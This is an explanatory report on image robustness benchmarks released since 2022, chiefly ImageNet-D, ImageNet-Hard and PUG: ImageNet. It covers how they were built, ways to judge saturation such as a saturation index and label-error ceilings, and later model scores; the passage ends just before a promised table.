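# How quickly image robustness benchmarks released since 2022 saturate under newer foundation models

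## Why were new image robustness tests built after 2022, and what kinds are there?

An image robustness benchmark is a set of labelled pictures used to test whether a recognition system still names objects correctly when the pictures differ from those it was trained on. For example, the object may be in an unlikely place, seen from an odd angle or made of an unusual material. Most of these benchmarks build on ImageNet, the photograph collection that computer vision researchers used to measure progress through the 2010s. From 2023 on, researchers built new ones because foundation models (large models trained once on very broad data and then used for many tasks) were doing well on the old ones.

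### ImageNet and its offshoots

The full ImageNet holds over 14 million photographs, sorted under the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary-like database of English, but benchmarking uses a smaller part. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which teams trained their systems on the same photographs and then named the objects in new ones. The task has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The organisers gathered candidate images from Flickr and search engines and paid crowdworkers to confirm that each one contained the intended object. Every photograph has one label, and some labels require fine distinctions because 120 of the classes are dog breeds.

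The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's best guess matches the label. Random guessing among 1,000 classes scores 0.1% on average. The contest became known for a more lenient measure, top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the model's five best guesses. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the winning top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, well below a trained human's error of roughly 5%, and the organisers then retired the classification track.

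The labels also have faults. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had annotators recheck 31,250 validation photographs from 625 of the classes. About 38% showed objects from more than one class, and about 4% showed no object from any class. Even a perfect recogniser would fail to match some of the original labels, so it would score below 100%.

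A low error rate on ImageNet also turned out to be a poor guide to a model's accuracy on other kinds of images. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cows, which tend to appear on green pasture, so a model can learn to identify them mostly from the grass. This shortcut works well as long as the test photographs resemble the training photographs, but it fails for a cow on a beach. The background in this example is a nuisance factor, meaning something that changes how an object looks in a picture but not what it is. Other nuisance factors include texture, pose, size and lighting, and a robust model stays accurate as they vary.

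By 2020 there were many robustness tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides them into synthetic and natural shifts. Synthetic shifts alter existing images, for instance by adding noise, blur or fake snow, as in the widely used ImageNet-C. Natural shifts use unmodified images from a different source. Examples include ObjectNet, for which workers photographed objects against varied backgrounds and from varied viewpoints, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an ImageNet model got wrong. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and even then most of the accuracy gap between the standard and shifted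 test sets remained.

### Recognition without task training

Models were soon trained on much more data. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying text.

CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. Training uses batches of N image-text pairs (N = 32,768) and no list of classes. It compares every image in a batch with every text, raising the cosine similarity of their embeddings (a measure of how closely they point in the same direction) for the N true pairs and lowering it for the N² − N false ones.

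To classify a photograph, one writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a ladle", then passes the captions through the text network and the photograph through the image network. The predicted class is the one whose caption has the highest cosine similarity to the image. This method is called zero-shot classification, and zero-shot accuracy is a model's accuracy on a classification task without training on that task's labelled images. The wording of the captions has some effect on accuracy. On ImageNet, adding "A photo of a" before the class name raised accuracy by 1.3 points, and combining 80 phrasings raised it by another 3.5. CLIP and later systems of the same type, such as Google's SigLIP, are called image-text models.

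The best zero-shot CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, a 2015 network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs. On seven natural shifts, zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. When Radford and colleagues fitted a classifier to CLIP's image features using ImageNet's training photographs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. They could not say with confidence why, and noted that CLIP's large and varied training data might matter as much as the zero-shot method.

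A multimodal language model, such as GPT-4o or Qwen3-VL, also takes an image as input, but it answers in text, which makes it awkward to score. An image-text model only ranks the captions it is given, so its answer is always one of the classes. A multimodal language model may reply "a small brown dog on a sofa" when the benchmark expects "Norfolk terrier". Kisel and colleagues compare three ways to get a class from the model: matching a free answer to the nearest class name, offering a handful of options, and putting all 1,000 class names in the prompt. The choice can change a model's score considerably.

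### Why the old tests gave out

ImageNet-A shows the change most clearly. To build it, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded many photographs, deleted those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and picked clear pictures by hand from the rest. They started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, of which 8,925 remained after the ResNet-50 filter and 80 made the final set. The full dataset has 7,500 images in 200 classes, and they estimate human accuracy on it at about 90%.

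*ImageNet-Hard* (Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared old and new models on the same test. ResNet-50 scored 0.21%, while CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, scored 71.28%. Both models score about 75% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

Part of that contrast comes from the way the set was made. ResNet-50 had to score near zero, since its mistakes determined which pictures were kept. But DenseNet-121, which had no part in the filtering, also scored only about 2%, so the difficulty was common to a generation of models trained on ImageNet alone. The pictures were much less difficult for CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues tested several older sets and argue more broadly that these sets now challenge only models trained on ImageNet, provided each image is given its most favourable crop.

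ImageNet-C became less useful because its distortions are familiar to models trained on large collections of web images. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such collection, the public, captioned LAION-400M, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and bad weather that ImageNet-C adds artificially. Scores on the older sets were saturating, meaning that the best models' scores were too close together near the maximum to show which model was better.

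There were also practical reasons to build new tests. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) point out in *ImageNet-D* that test sets gathered from the web can contain only what is already there, and that collecting ObjectNet took 5,982 workers. Earlier synthetic test images were cheaper to make but looked artificial. ImageNet-9, for example, cuts objects out of one photograph and pastes them into another, which often leaves them misshapen or in the wrong place.

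### Three kinds of successor

Li and colleagues responded by inventing stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. Other researchers changed where the test images come from, and their work falls into three kinds.

Some tests use generated images. ImageNet-D, released in March 2024, uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that produces pictures from written descriptions. Zhang and colleagues combined object names with backgrounds, textures and materials in prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field". CLIP recognised most of the resulting pictures, so they kept only those that several chosen models all got wrong, and had people check them.

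Other benchmarks pool the hardest images from existing ones. To build ImageNet-Hard, released in April 2023, Taesiri and colleagues ran CLIP ViT-L/14 on images from ImageNet and its offshoots, trying 324 combinations of zoom and position on each. They kept only the images that CLIP misclassified every time. Human reviewers then removed images with doubtful labels.

The third approach is to render scenes from three-dimensional models. In *PUG* (2023), a team from Meta and the Mila institute in Montreal used the Unreal Engine, software for making video games, to produce the set PUG: ImageNet, released in August 2023. It varies one nuisance factor at a time, so that a drop in accuracy points to a particular cause. According to the team, photographs give the experimenter little control, and older renderings that gave more control looked less realistic. They also argued against using diffusion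 models to make test images, because an image may not match the whole prompt, which leaves its contents uncertain. The human checking in ImageNet-D addresses this problem but makes each new image more expensive.

| Set | Source of images | Number of images | Classes | Can new images be made? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-D | Stable Diffusion | 4,835 | 113 | Yes, with fresh filtering and human checks |
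| ImageNet-Hard | Seven existing ImageNet-type sets | 10,980 | 1,000 | No, except by sifting further existing sets |
| PUG: ImageNet | Unreal Engine scenes | 88,328 | 151 | Yes, at about one second per image |

Scores on test sets with different numbers of classes are not directly comparable, because choosing among 113 class names is easier than choosing among 1,000.

### Reading a higher score

Suppose a newer model scores twenty points higher on one of these sets than any model did when the set came out. The obvious reading is that it copes better with unusual pictures. Taori and colleagues show with a small example why this may be wrong. One model scores 80% on ordinary images and 75% on a shifted set. Another scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher shifted score, yet it loses 14 points to the shift where the first loses 5. To separate the two things they define effective robustness:

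effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − accuracy expected from the model's ordinary score

Effective robustness is the difference between a model's accuracy and the accuracy expected from the trend across standard ImageNet models. A model on the trend has an effective robustness of zero, however high its score. A general improvement in accuracy still helps someone who only wants objects recognised, but it does not show that the model has stopped relying on cues such as the grass behind cows.

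Exposure to similar pictures in training is harder to rule out, and it can have a large effect. When Li and colleagues gave a CLIP-based model extra training on their own distortions, its accuracy on the mosaic images rose from 45.2% to 80.6%. But exposure probably doesn't fully explain how well models do. On distortions chosen because they are very rare on the web, the best models without such training still matched or beat the best human observers under most conditions.

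Some gains have little to do with what the benchmark was meant to test. Taesiri and colleagues raised ResNet-50's score on ImageNet-A from almost nothing to 14.58% by enlarging the photographs and cropping to the centre, without changing the network. Kisel and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels also raised one multimodal language model's score by 10.8 points, while the best supervised model's score hardly changed.

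The meaning of a newer model's higher score on ImageNet-D, ImageNet-Hard or PUG: ImageNet depends on how the images were chosen, what the model had previously been exposed to, and how its answers were scored.

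## How can one tell that a benchmark has saturated?

A benchmark has saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer distinguish them. The ceiling is the highest score a perfect recogniser could get, given that some labels are wrong or ambiguous and some images are unreadable. If the best models tie well below the ceiling, progress has stagnated but the benchmark has not saturated, because a better model could still score much higher.

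*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed working definition of saturation. Some researchers call a benchmark saturated when models match human accuracy, others when models pass a fixed score or the top scores bunch together. For robustness benchmarks, another possible criterion is that models do as well on the unusual images as on ordinary ImageNet. The same benchmark can be saturated by one of these criteria but not by another.

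### Human accuracy and fixed scores

There is little data on human accuracy, which makes it a weak threshold for judging saturation. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) points out that the familiar human error rate on ImageNet, about 5%, comes from a single graduate student. Russakovsky and colleagues also tested a second trained annotator, who got 31 of 258 images wrong, or 12%. A model with an 8% error rate would outperform only the second annotator. People also make errors that have little to do with eyesight, and nearly half of one annotator's errors came from overlooking the right class among the 1,000 options.

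Models can also score higher than humans and still have much room for improvement. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) compared two large models with the best available human labeller on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, accepting any correct label where a photograph had several. The models scored 97.8% and 98.6%, and the human 97.4%. The models led because they did better on animals and other living things. On objects, the human beat both models with 99.0%. A panel of five reviewers also examined the weaker model's apparent mistakes on about 20,000 photographs and judged that around 40% of the real ones would be obvious to a person.

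On that larger set the two models made 378 and 249 mistakes, so the test could still separate them after both had passed human accuracy. Akhtar and colleagues leave human accuracy out of their definition partly for this reason. For language tests, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) concludes that the evidence was too poor to show whether models had overtaken people.

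A fixed score threshold is easier to apply. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), which compares 41 language models at sorting requests by purpose, counts a test as saturated once more than half of the models score above 80%. The result depends on which models are compared, since adding enough weak ones would make a saturated test count as unsaturated.

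Other researchers apply a threshold to each question separately. *MMGist* (2026) tested 12 models on 23,250 questions from 18 tests of image understanding and found that average accuracy exceeded 90% on almost half of the questions. This is more informative than a threshold for the whole test, because the other half may still separate models well. But the results can depend on the rule chosen. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) treats a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models answer it correctly at the first attempt. Requiring eight models instead of three lowered one model's estimated science ability from 0.01 to −0.95 on the paper's scale.

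The bigger problem with using any fixed score as the threshold for saturation is that the highest achievable score varies between benchmarks. If 12% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that identifies every image correctly scores 88% and never reaches a 90% threshold. On a test with no label errors, a model can reach that threshold while still misclassifying a tenth of the images, so better models can still improve on it.

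### The gap to ordinary ImageNet

The natural goal on a robustness test is for a model to lose no accuracy on the unusual images. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), a model that scores 75% on ImageNet should also score 75% on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set with new photographs, because people can do equally well on both. Most ImageNet models instead lose about 12 points.

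This criterion only works if the two sets have the same ceiling. Taori and colleagues therefore restricted their natural shifts to sets whose labels people had thoroughly reviewed. Even for those sets, the assumption is imperfect. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes part of the ImageNetV2 drop to photographs that have several valid labels when the benchmark accepts only one.

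Wrong labels can make models look less robust than they are, especially on benchmarks built from images that models got wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) calculated the effective robustness (accuracy beyond what ordinary ImageNet scores would predict) of 22 image-text models on ImageNet-Hard. It was −3.7 points with the original labels and +2.1 with corrected ones, but many of the corrections came from AI judges. On the half of the set that comes from ImageNet itself, where human annotators supplied the corrections, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4 but remained negative. Wrong labels therefore explain some of the apparent weakness, though probably not all of it.

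The ordinary score is also an unreliable reference, because Kisel and colleagues found that correcting ImageNet's labels favours multimodal language models. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked all of the validation photographs in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found that these models gained 5 to 6 points, compared with at most 1.2 for supervised models. The old labels therefore understate a multimodal model's ordinary accuracy, which makes the gap between its ordinary and robustness scores look smaller than it is. Even an accurate gap doesn't show whether the best models still differ from one another.

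### Telling the best models apart

One possible sign that a benchmark no longer separates models is that its best score stops rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* gives ImageNet as an example of saturation, because the best score was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 points the next year. Yet *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) uses ImageNet to illustrate continuous growth. A short flat stretch is weak evidence either way. Ott and colleagues point out that a record can stop rising because models have stopped improving, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the ceiling. Only about half of the 3,765 benchmarks they collected had results from three or more different dates, so a flat record may just mean that few people have tried.

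Akhtar and colleagues instead compare the top models with one another at a single point in time. They call a benchmark saturated if the top models are statistically alike and are approaching the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call it stagnated. They summarize the evidence in a saturation index, S, which they designed to compare 60 text benchmarks.

The calculation starts with the k highest scores, written as fractions from s₁ (the best) down to sₖ. By default k is 5. The number of test images, n, is then scaled down to an effective number:

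n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

This number determines how much the difference between the best and the k-th score could vary by chance, its standard error:

SE = √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + sₖ(1 − sₖ)] / n_eff}

The difference itself, divided by this standard error, gives a ratio of signal to noise, and the index turns that ratio into a number between 0 and 1:

R = (s₁ − sₖ) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

If the top scores are identical, R is 0 and S is 1. As the scores spread out, S falls quickly towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues sort values of S into five bins: very low (below 0.01), low (0.01 to 0.3), moderate (0.3 to 0.7), high (0.7 to 0.9) and very high (0.9 and above).

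The best and k-th models can be statistically indistinguishable on a benchmark in the "low" bin, because the bins don't match the usual significance test. By the conventional 95% standard, two scores are indistinguishable when R is 1.96 or less, which corresponds to an S of about 0.02 or more. A benchmark reaches the "high" bin only when the difference between the two models is less than about 0.6 standard errors.

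### The index on ImageNet-D's first scores

ImageNet-D's release scores show how much the evaluation settings matter. In the main results of Zhang and colleagues, the top three models on its 4,835 images were the multimodal language models MiniGPT-4 (71.96%), LLaVA-1.5 (71.95%) and a version of LLaVA-NeXT (64.76%). Each model chose between two class names per image, so guessing would score 50%.

With k = 3 and α = 0.5, the effective number of images is √4,835, or about 70, and the standard error is about 7.9 points. First and third place differ by 7.2 points, so R is about 0.92 and S is about 0.43, which is moderate. With α = 1, all 4,835 images count, so the standard error falls to 0.94 points, R rises to 7.6, and S is practically 0. With k = 2, the comparison is between MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, whose scores differ by less than a single image contributes, and S is about 1 for either value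 of α.

The fuller results in Zhang and colleagues' appendix include a second version of LLaVA-NeXT, built on a different language model. It scored 72.90%, the highest of all. Adding this one model raises S for k = 3 from 0.43 to 0.98.

| Models included | k | S with α = 0.5 | S with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results only | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Main results only | 3 | 0.43 | practically 0 |
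| Both versions of LLaVA-NeXT | 2 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Both versions of LLaVA-NeXT | 3 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| Both versions of LLaVA-NeXT | 4 | 0.34 | practically 0 |
| Both versions of LLaVA-NeXT | 5 | 0.0002 | practically 0 |

With the full list and α = 0.5, the same scores indicate very high saturation for k = 3 but very little for k = 5, because the fifth model, the original LLaVA, scored only 49.65%.

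Akhtar and colleagues report similar instability across their own collection. When they changed k or α, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same (rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.92), but only 18% to 48% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. The index is therefore better suited to ranking a large collection of benchmarks than to determining whether a single one has saturated.

They chose α = 0.5 because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise rarely have looked saturated. That reason doesn't apply to a single test of known size, so α = 1, which gives the ordinary standard error, is the more natural choice there. Even then, the formula is approximate. It usually overstates the noise in the difference between two scores, because the models all see the same images and tend to fail on the same ones.

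A more basic limitation is that the formula has no independent ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score instead, so the best model is always at the "ceiling", whether it scores 72% or 99%. A high S shows that the top scores are close together, but not whether the benchmark is saturated or progress on it has stalled.

Majumdar (2026) goes further in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applying the index to several kinds of language task and finding that most writing benchmarks combine high values with top scores well below the maximum. He takes this as a sign that the tasks are partly subjective and have a low ceiling. He may be right about writing, but a plateau alone is poor evidence of a low ceiling. Ott and colleagues grouped 1,079 score histories by shape, and 241 of them best fitted a pattern of stagnation followed by a sudden jump. A better model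 might still beat two models tied at 72% on ImageNet-D. To tell whether scores have reached the ceiling, one needs an estimate of it from a source other than the leaderboard.

### Where the ceiling lies

Wrong labels lower the ceiling, the highest score a perfect recogniser can reach. If a share w of the labels is wrong, and the recogniser never names an object that isn't there, the ceiling is at most 1 − w. Volkov and colleagues estimate that about 12% of ImageNet labels are wrong, which implies a ceiling of about 88%. An earlier relabelling, ReaL, implies 15.7% by Guo's count, and so a ceiling of about 84%. The two efforts agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of photographs, so the ceiling is uncertain by several points even with careful checking.

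Photographs with several objects can lower the highest achievable score further. Guo counts another 30% of ImageNet's photographs as correctly labelled but showing more than one labelled object. A perfect recogniser that had to choose at random between two valid answers on each of them would lose another 15 points.

Labelling errors limit the score a model can reach through accurate recognition, but a model can exceed that limit by repeating the errors. The best models score about 91% on ImageNet's original labels, and they have presumably learned the habits of the people who labelled the training photographs, including some of their mistakes. Guo found evidence of such undeserved credit when he rescored the ImageNet photographs in ImageNet-Hard, accepting only objects that annotators had found in the picture. The best model lost 13% of the answers originally counted as correct.

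Selecting images that models get wrong tends to lower the ceiling, because a model also fails when it is right and the label is wrong. Guo writes the share of wrong labels after selection as

θ = πc / f

where π is the share of wrong labels beforehand, c is the share of wrongly labelled images that pass the selection, and f is the share of all images that pass. He applied ImageNet-D's rule, that four chosen models must all fail, to ImageNet's validation photographs. The rule let through 10.8% of them, and the share of wrong labels rose from 11.1% to 41.4%. Put differently, about 40% of the wrongly labelled photographs passed, against about 7% of the correctly labelled ones. ImageNet-D itself should be much cleaner than this, since people checked its images after the selection. But checking doesn't always remove the problem: ImageNet-Hard's developers estimated that 14.7% of its labels were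 still unreliable after their review.

A benchmark's accepted answers can also become outdated as models improve. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel review 676 apparent mistakes by one model, and in 298 cases the panel found that the model was right, the answer was unclear or the label was faulty. After the review, the model's accuracy rose from 96.3% to 97.9%. Similarly, *MMGist* reports that 27.8% of the 695 questions that none of its 12 models answered correctly were defective. The last few points below 100% are therefore especially doubtful as a measure of model error.

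Agreement between annotators is different from both human accuracy and the ceiling, although people sometimes use it as a measure of one or the other. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists it among the ways developers of language benchmarks have measured human performance. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 82% of the time. A perfect recogniser would agree with each of them 90% of the time.

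Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, showed in simulations that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. They trained a simple model on the labels of two noisy annotators. The annotators matched each other with an F1 score (a common measure of classification accuracy) of 0.58, while the model matched them with 0.67 because it had learned the underlying rule and not the noise. This advantage disappears when the model lacks information that the annotators use.

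ImageNet-D's 91.09% is an agreement figure of this kind. Zhang and colleagues showed workers an image with its intended class, such as "chair", and asked whether they could recognise that object in the image and whether the object shown could be used as one. Confirming a suggested class is easier than choosing one from 113. The figure suggests that most labels are reasonable and that the ceiling is well above 72%, but it doesn't show how accurately people would name the objects.

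### The share of headroom closed

Ott and colleagues measure progress by dividing each improvement by the distance between the first and last reported results. The steps on any benchmark then add up to 100%, whether the last result is 60% or 99%. This shows when the progress happened, but not how much is left. Replacing the last result with the ceiling solves the problem:

share of headroom closed = (later score − release score) / (ceiling − release score)

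The result is 0 if a newer model does no better than the models available when the benchmark was released, and 1 if it reaches the ceiling. A value above 1 means that the ceiling estimate is too low or that the model is matching wrong labels.

The release score should be the best one published with the benchmark, and the later score must come from asking the question in the same way. Starting from a weak model's score would exaggerate later progress. ResNet-101, for example, scored 12.64% on ImageNet-D. Measured from that score, LLaVA-NeXT had already closed 69% of the gap to a perfect score on the day the benchmark came out.

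The share of headroom a model has closed also depends heavily on the ceiling. If a newer model scored 85% on ImageNet-D under the original two-option question, up from 72.90%, it would have closed 45% of the headroom with a ceiling of 100%, but 71% with a ceiling of 90%. Where nobody has measured the ceiling, assuming 100% gives the lowest possible share, so the true share is at least that large. A share close to 100% doesn't establish saturation by itself, because the best models may differ by more than the standard error.

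## How far have newer models closed the gap on diffusion-generated images?

On ImageNet-D, the best later score found for an image-text model is about 64%, compared with 22% for the best one tested when the benchmark came out in March 2024. That rise covers just over half of the gap between 22% and a perfect score. But the higher-scoring model, Google's SigLIP, dates from 2023, so part of the rise is only because the first tests left out a strong model. Another part probably comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the images.

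### Making the images

ImageNet-D used the 113 object classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet. Its nuisance factors were 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials from Broden, an older dataset of labelled scenes, textures and materials. Pairing each object with one background, texture or material at a time gives 61,811 combinations. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images from fixed prompts such as "A backpack made of leather", and the object named in the prompt became the correct label.

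Prompting a diffusion model for unusual scenes was not enough to produce a hard test. CLIP ViT-L/14 correctly classified 95.8% of the generated images with varied backgrounds, 94.0% of those with varied textures and 93.8% of those with varied materials. It scored only 74.6% on ImageNet and 66.9% on ObjectNet.

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the images that all four surrogate models (the models used to find difficult images) misclassified. Three were versions of CLIP: ViT-L/14, a variant of it that takes larger images, and one built on ResNet-50. The fourth was an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's labels.

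In many of the remaining errors, the model names an object that fits the background. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. Zhang and colleagues used CLIP to find the ImageNet photographs most similar to each ImageNet-D picture. The matches often had a similar background, or an object usually found with that background, instead of the object in the picture.

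Graduate students first checked the pictures to remove those that didn't match their labels, looking for pictures that clearly showed a single object of the intended class. Zhang and colleagues then measured label quality by collecting answers from ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers per image.

Zhang and colleagues hid test items among the 20 or so images in each task. One was an easy picture of the intended object, one showed a different object, and others were repeats. They discarded the answers of anyone who rejected the easy picture, accepted the wrong object or answered a repeated image differently. The 679 workers who passed completed 1,540 tasks. Their 91.09% agreement covers only a sample of the images.

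The finished set has 4,835 images, of which 3,764 vary the background, 573 the material and 498 the texture. Backgrounds account for 78% of the overall score, so a model that does well on odd backgrounds can score well overall while doing badly on odd materials.

### Scores at release

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. The supervised and image-text models chose among class names. The multimodal language models had only two options, the correct class and the wrong class that CLIP ViT-L/14 rated highest, so their scores aren't comparable with the other models' scores.

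| Model | Question | ImageNet | ImageNet-D | Gap at release (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Class names | 67.66% | 12.64% | 55.02 |
| ViT-L/16 | Class names | 68.67% | 9.27% | 59.40 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Class names | 67.95% | 21.90% | 46.05 |
| LLaVA | Two options | 79.32% | 49.65% | 29.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Two options | 88.77% | 71.96% | 16.81 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Two options | 89.08% | 71.95% | 17.13 |
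| LLaVA-NeXT (34B language model) | Two options | 85.83% | 64.76% | 21.07 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (13B language model) | Two options | 86.83% | 72.90% | 13.93 |

In the ImageNet column, Zhang and colleagues give an ordinary ResNet-50 a score of 65.8%, about ten points below the figure that Taesiri and colleagues report for that network. Zhang and colleagues may have counted only the classes shared with ObjectNet, which could explain the difference. The gaps between ImageNet and ImageNet-D scores are still useful for comparing models within the table, but subtracting an ImageNet-D score from an ImageNet score published elsewhere would be a mistake.

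Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on ImageNet-D, but this trend mostly reflects differences between types of model. The 17 supervised networks ranged from 57% to 72% on ImageNet, yet all scored between 7% and 14% on ImageNet-D. Three CLIP models with ImageNet scores in the same range reached about 22%. Among the CLIP models, ViT-B/16 beat ViT-B/32 by 3.9 points on ImageNet but by only 0.3 on ImageNet-D. CLIP's different training seems to have helped more than a modest gain in ImageNet accuracy did, even though three of the surrogate models used to select the benchmark's images were CLIP models.

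LLaVA's 49.65% is no better than guessing, and its 36.28% on images with unusual materials is well below chance. This may be because LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and the wrong option was always the incorrect label that CLIP scored highest.

Zhang and colleagues noted that LLaVA-NeXT scored below the older LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet-D, although it does better on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. They took this as a sign that ImageNet-D measures something other benchmarks miss. But that version of LLaVA-NeXT uses Hermes-Yi, a language model with 34 billion parameters. Their appendix lists another version that uses Vicuna 13B, as LLaVA-1.5 does, and it scored higher than the Hermes-Yi version. The low score therefore seems to come from the choice of language model rather than the newer LLaVA design.

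Similar total scores can also look like stagnation when parts of the benchmark still clearly separate the leading models. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT and MiniGPT-4 finished within a point of each other overall. LLaVA-NeXT did better on backgrounds (75.9% against 71.8%), but MiniGPT-4 did better on textures (72.5% against 64.6%) and materials (72.5% against 60.4%). The difference on materials is more than four standard errors.

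Methods developed for ImageNet-C didn't help on ImageNet-D. Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of data augmentation on ResNet-50, including AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of each training photograph. All four reduced the network's error on ImageNet-C, and the most effective, DeepAugment, lowered the usual error measure from 81.7 to 70.3. On ImageNet-D, the network scored 10.2% without augmentation and between 8.8% and 10.1% with it. Because all the scores were so close to zero, the comparison could easily miss a small benefit, but it would have shown a gain like the one on ImageNet-C.

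More training data improved accuracy on all three parts of ImageNet-D. A ConvNeXt network first trained on ImageNet-22K, a much larger version of ImageNet, beat one trained only on the standard 1,000 classes, with the largest gain on backgrounds. Replacing an older network design with ConvNeXt, without the extra data, improved accuracy on backgrounds but slightly reduced it on textures and materials. Taori and colleagues found a similar benefit from extra data on natural shifts.

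### Earlier sets made with diffusion models

*ImageNet-E* (2023) uses diffusion models to alter ImageNet photographs, for instance by replacing the background or changing the size of the object. Background changes lowered accuracy by up to 13.34 points, and busy patterns such as leopard skin lowered it by up to 35.52 points.

On one of these patterns, every network trained to be robust did worse than a plain ResNet-50. One of these networks classified a goldfish as a dishwasher, perhaps because the pattern behind the fish resembled dishes. As with the augmentation methods on ImageNet-D, training against one kind of disturbance gave no protection against an unfamiliar background.

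Two other projects from 2023 produced counterfactual images, versions of a picture or class that differ in a chosen respect. Vendrow and colleagues made ImageNet*, and Prabhu and colleagues made LANCE, which uses language to direct the changes. Zhang and colleagues report that ImageNet-D lowers accuracy more than ImageNet-E, ImageNet* or LANCE.

Accuracy drops more on ImageNet-D than on the earlier sets, which Zhang and colleagues attribute partly to their search for the most difficult images. Before that search, CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 94% of the generated images correctly, which is better than its score on ImageNet, so without the filter there would have been no gap for that model. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that ImageNet-D's images are stranger than those in the earlier sets. The figures from 2023 also don't show how current models would do on ImageNet-E, ImageNet* or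 LANCE.

### Later scores

Two unrelated datasets are called ImageNet-D, so their scores can't be compared. One is the diffusion-generated set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) refers to the other, a 2022 dataset made up of the part of the DomainNet collection that fits ImageNet's classes.

A search found two later evaluations on the diffusion-generated set. In *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) tested CLIP, SigLIP and six versions of LLaVA that used either CLIP or SigLIP to process images. For each image, every model chose among four classes, made up of the correct class and the three wrong classes that a chosen model had rated highest. Tu and colleagues repeated the test with three different models supplying the wrong classes.

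SigLIP scored 65% on backgrounds and 61% on both textures and materials when the options were the correct class and the three wrong classes it ranked highest. Weighted by the number of images of each kind, the average is about 64%. SigLIP should get the same score when choosing from the full list of class names, as in the original test, because a correct class that ranks above the three strongest wrong ones also ranks above all the weaker ones.

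The same reasoning can be used to check how closely the set-up matches the one used at release. CLIP ViT-L/14 with larger images was one of the surrogates, so it misclassified every image in ImageNet-D when Zhang and colleagues selected them. It should therefore have scored 0% when choosing between the correct label and the three wrong labels it rated highest, but Tu and colleagues recorded 13% to 14%. Small differences in caption wording or image preparation could have changed some close decisions.

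If the set-up gave SigLIP the same boost as CLIP, SigLIP's comparable score would be about 50%, and it would have closed 36% of the headroom instead of 54%. The size of that correction is a guess, because a model that gets most images right may not gain as much from the changes as one that had been wrong every time.

The second evaluation, *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D* (Sahota, 2025), is a tutorial from Voxel51, a company that makes software for managing image datasets. Sahota tested the version of Apple's AIMv2 that supports zero-shot classification. It scored 41.92% when choosing among the dataset's own class names. Sahota also retested CLIP ViT-B/32 and got 25.07%, compared with 21.61% when ImageNet-D was released. This 3.5-point difference on an unchanged model again shows that the set-up affects the score.

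In the table below, headroom is the gap between the score of the best image-text model at release, a CLIP model built on ResNet-101, and an assumed ceiling of 100%.

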